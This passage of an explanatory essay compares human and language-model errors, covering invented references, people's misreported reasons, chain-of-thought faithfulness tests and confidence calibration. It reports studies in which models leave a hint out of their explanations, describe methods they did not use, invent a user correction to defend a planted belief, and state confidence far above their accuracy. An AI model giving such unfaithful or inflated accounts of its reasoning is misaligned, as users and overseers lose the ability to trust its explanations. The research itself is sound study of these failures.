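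An error counted as a *semantic illusion* if any version of the question produced the right answer. It counted as a "confabulation", in a narrower sense than usual, if the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at some point. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. The models had apparently been able to express uncertainty on most of the questions first classed as confabulations, but rarely did so without an invitation.

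The 62% probably overstates how much the models knew. On a typical question in that group, they were right on only about one rewording in six or eight. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would have a 65% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. Kim and colleagues didn't give people the same test, so we can draw an analogy with the Moses illusion but can't compare rates.

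### Error rates in citations and news stories

Researchers have measured some everyday human errors for decades. Jergas and Baethge study *quotation errors* in medical papers, where the cited source does not support the claim. In 2015 they combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, with major errors in 11.9%. In their 2025 update, which covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, the estimates were 16.9% and 8.0%. They found no clear sign that accuracy had improved over time.

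In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers. They reported errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories, though some of the errors were matters of judgment, such as misleading emphasis. Maier later found that newspapers had published corrections for fewer than 2% of the stories that sources had identified as factually wrong. Newsrooms' correction processes, which the EBU and BBC contrast with AI assistants, therefore miss most errors.

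The EBU and BBC study found major accuracy problems in 20% of the assistants' answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The 45% mentioned earlier combines several kinds of problem, so it is not a hallucination rate.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder reported that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references in its short literature reviews, compared with 18% for GPT-4. In a 2025 study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references in reviews on mental health. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the explanation by Kalai and colleagues, because less has been written about the last two disorders. These figures shouldn't be taken as current rates, because newer models have since replaced all three and assistants that search the web can look for a paper before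 citing it.

| What went wrong | Who made the error | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source does not support the claim | Authors of medical papers | Quotation | 16.9% |
| The same, major errors only | Authors of medical papers | Quotation | 8.0% |
| Any error, according to the story's sources | Newspaper journalists | Story | 61% |
| Major accuracy problem | AI assistants, 2025 | Answer | 20% |
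| Serious sourcing problem | AI assistants, 2025 | Answer | 31% |
| Reference does not exist | GPT-4o | Reference | 19.9% |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking people and AI, because a story or answer can contain many claims and is counted as having an error if even one is wrong. If each quotation in a medical paper independently had an 8% chance of a major error, a paper with ten quotations would have a 57% chance of containing at least one. The judges also differed. Maier asked people the stories were about, who knew the facts but may have disliked the coverage. The EBU and BBC used journalists, whose employers compete with AI assistants for readers.

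Even studies of AI alone often count different things. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, didn't combine their results into one rate, partly because the definitions and measures varied so much.

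The closest numbers in the table, 16.9% and 19.9%, describe different errors. An author who misquotes a real paper has usually misread it, exaggerated its findings or copied someone else's description of it. A reader can still look up the paper and see what it found. An invented reference provides no evidence, and anyone who trusts it will believe in research that nobody has done.

People occasionally cite papers that don't exist. The publisher Elsevier used a fictional article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format references, and the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that nearly 400 publications had cited it. Many of those authors had probably left the example in their reference list by accident. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reported at least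 100 invented references in about 50 of them. Even if chatbots wrote those references, the authors submitted them without checking, and the reviewers missed them.

Invented references should be easier to catch than misquotations, because searching a library catalogue or database will usually expose them. To catch a misquotation, someone has to read the source.

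## Are people's explanations of their own decisions more truthful than a model's?

A loan officer who turns down a mortgage may say the reason was the applicant's unstable income. The officer can believe this and still be wrong, because people can be mistaken about what influenced their decisions. Language models can also give wrong reasons for their answers. These errors resemble the false memories and invented facts in the previous section, except that the false statement is about the decision-maker's own reasons.

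### People who misreport their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

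In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words that might influence their later answers. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked whether the pairs could have affected their answers, only about a third thought they probably had.

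Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any role.

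Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their choices with general theories of cause and effect, much as an outsider would. They tested 152 students with a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib did not detectably change the passage's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect.

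On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who rejects someone with no income will probably give the true reason. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often everyday explanations are false. Some of the people who denied that a cue had influenced them were probably right. If a cue raises the share of people saying "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway.

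*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they are aware of the process of deciding. A shopper could accurately report comparing the fabrics and settling on the last pair without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the mortgage applicant, who wants to know what caused the lender's decision.

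### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment on what they called *choice blindness*. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants did not object to 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had originally chosen.

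Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with text. Fifty online workers compared pairs of AI responses, as raters do for chatbot training. A later page sometimes showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

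In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight choices per person. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified more than 80% of the swaps they had let pass and rarely flagged choices that hadn't been swapped. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

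The result was weaker for faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. In a second experiment, 23 people later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they said nothing. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants detected the swaps, though pupils might also widen at a surprise the person isn't aware of.

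People therefore seem to know their own choices better than the 2005 experiment suggested, but that doesn't make their explanations more truthful. Of the ten participants who never objected, eight admitted knowingly giving reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen, which would have misled anyone who relied on their explanations.

### Testing a model's reasoning with a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. A faithful explanation need not list every internal calculation.

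To test whether a model explains its decisions truthfully, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count it as influenced and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint on 21 of them, its acknowledgement rate is 70%.

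Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six types of hint and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In one, the model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any matching mention, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

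| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
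| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the hint and on the scoring. With Claude as the scorer, models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 36% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chen and co-authors that found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young thinks DeepSeek-R1 did much better in the newer test partly because the hints were more explicit and the scoring was more generous.

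Users who read only a model's final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in their reasoning 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the instructions asked the models to select one answer and did not ask for an explanation, so many may have just left it out.

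*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the researchers sampled many responses to the same question, one small model mentioned a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. Other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped with less conspicuous hints. The objection is fair about what the model can report, but someone who gets a single explanation will still be misled if it leaves out the deciding factor.

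A model's explanation can also describe a method the model didn't use. Researchers examining the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using a shortcut for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the explanation "my mother uses Tide", this was a plausible account of how someone might reach that answer.

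### Models that defend a planted belief

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) describes a closer counterpart to choice blindness. Ou asked six open-weight models for a haiku on one topic and, without changing the written request, altered their internal activity so that they treated a different topic as the one requested. In 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic, the model named the planted topic when it had to quote the request back. Ou could reliably score the poems of four models, and those poems were about the planted topic 99% of the time.

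Even when a warning named the true topic, the models wrote only about that topic in 3% of cases. Some explained the conflict by inventing a user mistake. One model was asked for a haiku about a quark, but its reasoning stated that the user had "corrected themselves" and wanted one about antibiotics. The model that Ou examined most closely invented such stories in 46% of the cases where the warning named the true topic. Otherwise it simply insisted on the planted topic.

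The comparison with choice blindness has limits. Johansson and colleagues changed the photograph in a participant's hand, whereas Ou changed the model's internal representation of what the user wanted, which is more like tampering with a person's memory. Ou's method also requires access that ordinary users don't have, and the models were fairly small. The experiment shows that a coherent explanation can be completely wrong about the request, but it doesn't measure how often this happens without tampering.

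*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model made a secret choice. Without tampering with the model's internals, the researchers let randomness in its word selection determine the choice. When they later asked for an explanation, the model justified whichever choice had come up. But when they had put both a choice and a reason into the conversation beforehand, the model reported that reason. A model can therefore explain a choice accurately when the reason is in the conversation, but its explanation can sound just as convincing when there was no reason.

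### How closely the human and model experiments match

Just under a third of Maier's participants mentioned his hint, while the models in Young's test acknowledged theirs 40% to 90% of the time. The experiments differ in almost every respect, so these results don't show that models are more truthful.

| | Experiments on people | Hint tests on models |
|---|---|---|
| The influence | A position, a word from an earlier task or a swinging cord | Usually a sentence that names an answer |
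| How researchers identify it | Mostly by comparing groups | By asking the same model with and without the hint |
| When the explanation comes | After the choice, in reply to a question | Before the final answer |
| What counts as admitting it | The person names the influence, sometimes only under questioning | The written reasoning acknowledges the hint |

The first difference probably favours the models. Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that people would do much better with a noticeable and plausible influence, such as a professor's opinion. The timing may also favour the models. Thinking aloud during a task leaves less to reconstruct than answering questions afterwards, and it more closely resembles a chain of thought. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who opposed Nisbett and Wilson in a long debate about introspection, as calling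 verbal reports "a rich source of data". Young tested no people, so for a matched comparison researchers would still need to give people and models the same questions and hints and ask both to think aloud.

Wu came closer by testing 15 models as well as the 50 workers. After each model had chosen a response and explained its choice, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The workers missed 91% of the swaps, but they saw only the swapped response, whereas the models' input still included their original choice and reasons.

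When Wu kept the choice on record but not the reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six of the 15 models still caught nearly every false claim. In a test the workers didn't face, Wu correctly stated the models' choice but pushed them to reverse it, and the median model did so 91% of the time.

People and models both seem to have little inside knowledge of what drives their answers. The students who had not read about the messy crib predicted its effect much as the readers reported it, which suggests that the readers had little inside knowledge of what had moved them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models for such knowledge by comparing each model's answers about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities it assigned to them. A model's answers matched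 its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. This is good evidence against inside knowledge in that area, but the models were not explaining decisions, and newer models might do better.

### Does equal opacity justify an equal standard?

These experiments matter to the dispute over how much explanation people should demand from AI. Hill sets out the argument he finds in Zerilli and his co-authors as follows:

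1. People reveal no more about how they reach decisions than opaque AI systems do.
2. If so, critics are wrong to want more transparency from opaque AI.
3. Critics are therefore wrong to want it.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* supports the first premise with evidence that people often misreport their reasons. It recommends explaining AI decisions as people explain theirs, by giving reasons rather than describing internal mechanisms. Vaassen (2022) points out in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that a rejected job applicant hears that their references were unconvincing, not what happened in the committee members' brains. Zerilli later proposed testing whether such explanations let people predict a system's decisions much better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions (quoted in Peters, 2022, *Explainable AI lacks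 regulative reasons*).

Models now seem able to pass part of that test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But supporting the first premise also requires a comparison with human explanations, which is missing. The premise is plausible, given how badly people did in the experiments above, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

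Peters rejects the premise for a different reason. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who give a reason for a decision often commit themselves to acting on that reason in future.
2. This makes their later behaviour easier to predict from the reasons they gave.
3. AI explanation systems do not regulate themselves in this way.
4. Human decisions are therefore sometimes more transparent than AI decisions.

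A loan officer who cites unstable income when rejecting an applicant may feel bound to apply the same rule to the next one. Choice-blindness research offers some support for this. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to prefer the option that the experimenter swapped in for the one they chose. But if the officer's stated reason was false, applying it later only makes it a better guide to future decisions, and the applicant who was already rejected still has no true explanation.

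The third step needs revising for language models. Peters was writing mainly about separate programs that infer why another system reached its decision, whereas a language model's reasoning comes before its answer and can affect it. In the secret-choice game, the models' later preferences followed their earlier choice in about 99% of cases, so what a model has written can affect what it does later in the same conversation. Peters's contrast is stronger across conversations, because a model starting a new one has no record of the reasons it gave before.

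Hill disputes the second premise instead. He argues that two decision-makers can reveal equally little, yet the processes they hide can be very different. A biased loan officer will probably be biased in familiar ways, while an AI system may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. He would also refuse to entrust decisions to any humans whose hidden processes were as varied, fast-changing and potentially indifferent to human concerns as an AI's.

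The hint tests support part of Hill's argument. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90% across 12 models, and two models from DeepSeek differed by 15 percentage points, so experience with one system is a poor guide to the next. The students' shared misjudgment of the crib passage fits Hill's view that human opacity is fairly uniform, though Nisbett and Wilson did not set out to measure that. The tests don't show whether AI's hidden processes are more dangerous, which matters more to his argument. Even so, the second premise fails as a general rule, because how closely others should check a decision-maker depends on more than how much it reveals.

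Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend asking for more transparency from algorithms. Their case is especially convincing for malfunctions. If a faulty sensor causes an aircraft's software to push the nose down, engineers need to know which part failed. Hearing that the system was trying to prevent a stall doesn't help them. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people's right to privacy may protect them from intrusive forms of transparency that would be acceptable for a machine.

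Vaassen argues that people need to know what affects life-changing decisions so that they can plan their lives, for example by getting better references before they next apply for a job. This is a reason to demand explanations from committees and algorithms alike. The argument also requires explanations to name the real causes, so the experiments on people count against human decision-makers too.

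Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that people only think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, because they project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. This would help explain why people worry more about algorithms even though human decisions are also opaque. It would also explain some of the demand for AI transparency, without showing that the demand is mistaken. Someone may overestimate how well they understand a loan officer and still be right that the bank's software needs closer checking.

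Models also allow checks that people don't. The bank can remove a detail from a model's input and rerun the decision, but it can't erase a loan officer's memory of an applicant's accent and have the officer decide again. Researchers can sometimes intervene inside the model as well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they swapped an internal feature associated with Texas for one associated with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the model's own explanation would be.

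Such checks take a lot of work, and Šekrst and Geld warn that newer tools that translate a model's internal activity into English may identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. For the mortgage decision, rerunning the application with one detail changed would take less work, and the applicant would learn more from it than from the officer's or the model's own explanation.

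## Who knows better when they are wrong, people or models?

A loan officer or a chatbot that can't give the true reason for an answer may still be able to tell how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers test this by asking for a percentage confidence with each answer and comparing it with how often the answers are right. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person or model is right on 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence.

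### Three measures of confidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow a simple measure from psychology:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Suppose someone answers ten questions with an average confidence of 90% and gets seven right. Their overconfidence is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence.

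This average can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose someone gives five answers at 100% confidence and five at 60%, and gets four right in each group. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so overconfidence is zero, although neither percentage was accurate. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, avoids this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

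ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Both groups in the example are off by 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points.

Neither measure shows whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. Ana states 90% every time. Ben states 99% for the seven he gets right and 69% for the three he gets wrong. Both average 90%, so both are overconfident by 20 points, and Ben's ECE is slightly worse than Ana's (21.4 points against 20). But anyone who double-checks the answers Ben gives with less than 80% confidence will catch all his errors. Ana's percentages don't help find hers because they are all the same.

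Researchers call Ben's advantage *sensitivity* or *discrimination*. They often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, 2026). With ties counted as half, Ana scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Ben scores 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published scores for language models mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model with well-calibrated confidence would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

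### What psychologists found in people

People are overconfident on average, but not on everything. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described what is now called the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose a student scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, but their confidence falls only half as far, from 85% to 65%. They are underconfident by 5 points on the easy test and overconfident by 15 on the hard one, without any vanity being involved. Other psychologists put more weight on motives.

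*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises an influential account by Moore and Healy of how people judge their own performance. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own score but believe they did better than others. On hard tasks, they overestimate their own score but believe they did worse. Moore and Healy attribute this to people knowing even less about others' performance than about their own, so their guesses about others stay even closer to the middle.

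The hard-easy effect complicates any comparison between people and models, even when both answer the same questions. If people get 90% right and a model gets 60%, the model may look more overconfident partly because the test was harder for it.

### The same questions at similar accuracy

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem, because people and some of the models were about equally accurate. The researchers combined facts from Wikidata into yes-or-no questions that took some reasoning to answer. They gave 2,000 of these questions to five models and ten to each of 545 people.

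| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |

When people said they were 100% certain, they were right only 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as the better models were at that level. At 50% confidence, people were right 54% of the time and were no longer overconfident. But GPT-4o and o1 became more overconfident as their stated confidence fell, with accuracy dropping about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. By the study's estimates, GPT-4o's answers at 90% confidence were right only a little more than half the time.

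Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong *Dunning-Kruger effect*, in which those who know least are also least able to notice how little they know. A person may recognise the name of a Roman emperor and realise that they know little Roman history, but the researchers argue that a model has no mechanism for noticing what its training left out. The steep drop can also be explained by GPT-4o's use of a narrow range of high confidence ratings, within which a small fall in confidence went with a large fall in accuracy. A user who knew this could read "90%" as roughly a 50% chance of being right. Even then, the ratings would be a weak guide, since stated confidence accounted for only about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o or o1 was right.

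Unlike the models, the people also had an incentive to report their confidence honestly. After each answer, the payment rule in effect compared the participant's stated confidence with a random number. If the number was lower, the participant won a prize if their answer was correct. If it was higher, they won the prize with a probability equal to that number. Someone who thought they had a 60% chance of being right but stated 90% could therefore lower their chance of winning. If the number was 75%, they would have a 60% chance of the prize instead of a 75% chance. The models were simply asked for their estimates.

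### Knowing when to press the buzzer

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence through behaviour. In a quiz tournament, 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B) heard progressively easier clues and could interrupt at any point to answer. Answering early keeps the other team from answering first, but a wrong answer loses points, so a good player waits until they are sure enough. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams, and all three models were overconfident when they had heard only a few clues.

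The tournament conditions favored the human players. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They were instructed to keep it wrong until near the end, and the researchers encouraged clues that produced confident wrong guesses. GPT-3.5 did not compete, but two newer OpenAI models did. Many of the human players were also experienced at judging when to buzz. The result shows that skilled quiz players were better at waiting on questions designed to trap a model, but it doesn't establish a general human advantage.

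### Before and after the task

Confidence can also improve with experience. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, on American football results, Oscar winners, a drawing game, trivia and facts about an unnamed university. In the last three, people and chatbots predicted their score before the main task and estimated it again afterwards. The drawing game, in which players guessed what 20 rough sketches showed, produced the clearest contrast:

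| | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then estimated that it had recognised 14. People's estimates became more accurate after the game, while both chatbots' became less accurate.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* overstates the project's findings when it concludes that only humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved in both of the studies it took part in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improved in the trivia study, where people's did not. After 22 trivia questions with two options each, people estimated that they had got 9.7 right, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing.

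Across all five studies, Cash and colleagues compared how far people's and chatbots' estimated scores were from their real ones. The chatbots were closer in 13 of the 24 comparisons, equal in four and further off in seven. In the trivia and university studies, neither people nor chatbots were much good at telling which of their individual answers were right. People's average AUROC was 0.55 in one study and 0.57 in the other, and the chatbots' ranged from 0.53 to 0.66.

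This looks inconsistent with the 4-point overconfidence that Sun and colleagues found in people, but a group average hides individual errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the football study, people on average expected to get 58.7% of games right and got 60.6%, a gap of only 1.9 points. Yet the typical individual was off by 15.7 points, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT-3.5. The individual error is the relevant figure for someone who asks one colleague for advice.

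Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they compared ordinary online participants with some of the best chatbots. They also note that repeated conversations with one chatbot are less independent than answers from different people.

### Models also have a hard-easy effect

Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o in June 2025 on science questions at high school, college and expert level. When asked for an answer and a confidence rating together, GPT-4o got 95% of the high school biology questions right, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3 points. On expert chemistry it got 35% right, but its confidence fell much less than its accuracy, so its ECE rose to 48.5 points.

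The researchers then asked the models to look at ten questions and estimate how many they could answer, without answering any. This reduced GPT-4o's ECE on expert chemistry to 16 points, but its confidence still responded less to difficulty than people's did. The human figures came from Moore and Healy's 2008 research, which used different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. When they state their confidence, they may therefore be partly imitating how an expert or a layman would talk.

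In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance test but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

These subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also wrote a test in which they could change only the difficulty. The researchers give the model a person's sex and minimum age, and it estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. When the estimate had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the real probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence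 was 81% and the real probability was 92%.

The five models sold as reasoning models did far better on this test, averaging 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. No people took the test, so it shows that models are biased in the same direction as people, but not whether their bias is larger. Reasoning may also make it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research in which long reasoning had this effect while raising accuracy.

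### Higher confidence in an answer labelled as its own

A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a question with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. On average, six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 8 to 22 points.

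The researchers tried all four options of each multiple-choice question this way. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence ratings should add up to 100%. They totalled roughly 200% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen, so its behaviour resembles that of the people who defended photographs they had rejected. But nobody gave people this test, so we can't conclude from it that models favour their own answers more than people do.

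The same experiments point to chat training as a cause of overconfidence. Chat-trained models were 3.7 points more accurate than versions trained only to predict text, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the programs that score responses during chat training tend to favour confident ones. This would add to the effect of grading that rewards guessing.

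Even when confidence predicts accuracy, it may not reflect self-knowledge. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The link between confidence and performance collapsed once the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed. The models could apparently recognise questions that are easy or hard for every model, but not their own strengths and weaknesses. People may have the same limitation, but this study did not test them.

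### How quickly the answer changes

Most of the models researchers have compared directly with people are now old. In a more recent study, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models and 1,667 adults could tell real portraits from AI-generated ones. The 14 models tested in June 2026 tended to be overconfident, but the leading models released in July were less so. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was also more accurate than adults in their twenties (92.8% against 88.5%).

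The paper's full title adds that models have not overtaken people's calibration, but it uses the word in a different sense, to mean the balance between suspicion and trust. People were about equally good at recognising real and AI-generated faces, whereas Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also called 23% of the real photographs fake. The confidence results are hard to compare because models rated their confidence for each image, while people answered a survey after finishing. More confident people tended to be more accurate, but that doesn't show whether any of them knew which of their answers were wrong.

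Newer models are not always better at recognizing their own errors, and size seems to matter too. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 on a set of medical questions, but the smaller GPT-5 nano had only 0.64, below the 0.87 of the earlier GPT-4.1 nano. Claims about whether AI knows when it is wrong should therefore include the model's name and a date.

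### Calibration scores without a human comparison

Sung and colleagues complained in 2025 that research on models' calibration lacked a human comparison, and much of the later work described here still has none. Readers who learn that 11 models were overconfident by 9 points can't tell whether people would have been overconfident by 3 points or 20 on the same questions. Psychologists have been publishing unflattering results about human confidence for about 50 years, but there is still an asymmetry in measurement because people and models usually haven't taken the same test.

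Whether this amounts to a double standard depends on how people use the score. A developer who wants to reduce a model's overconfidence doesn't need to compare it with people's. But a company that rejects a chatbot as too overconfident to replace its telephone advisers needs to compare the two, because the advisers may be no better at spotting their own errors than the trivia players were. Sung and colleagues argue that models should be at least as well calibrated as people, because users expect it and aren't prepared for errors that people would not make. Applying that minimum standard also requires measuring people's calibration.

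### When confident wording misleads the reader

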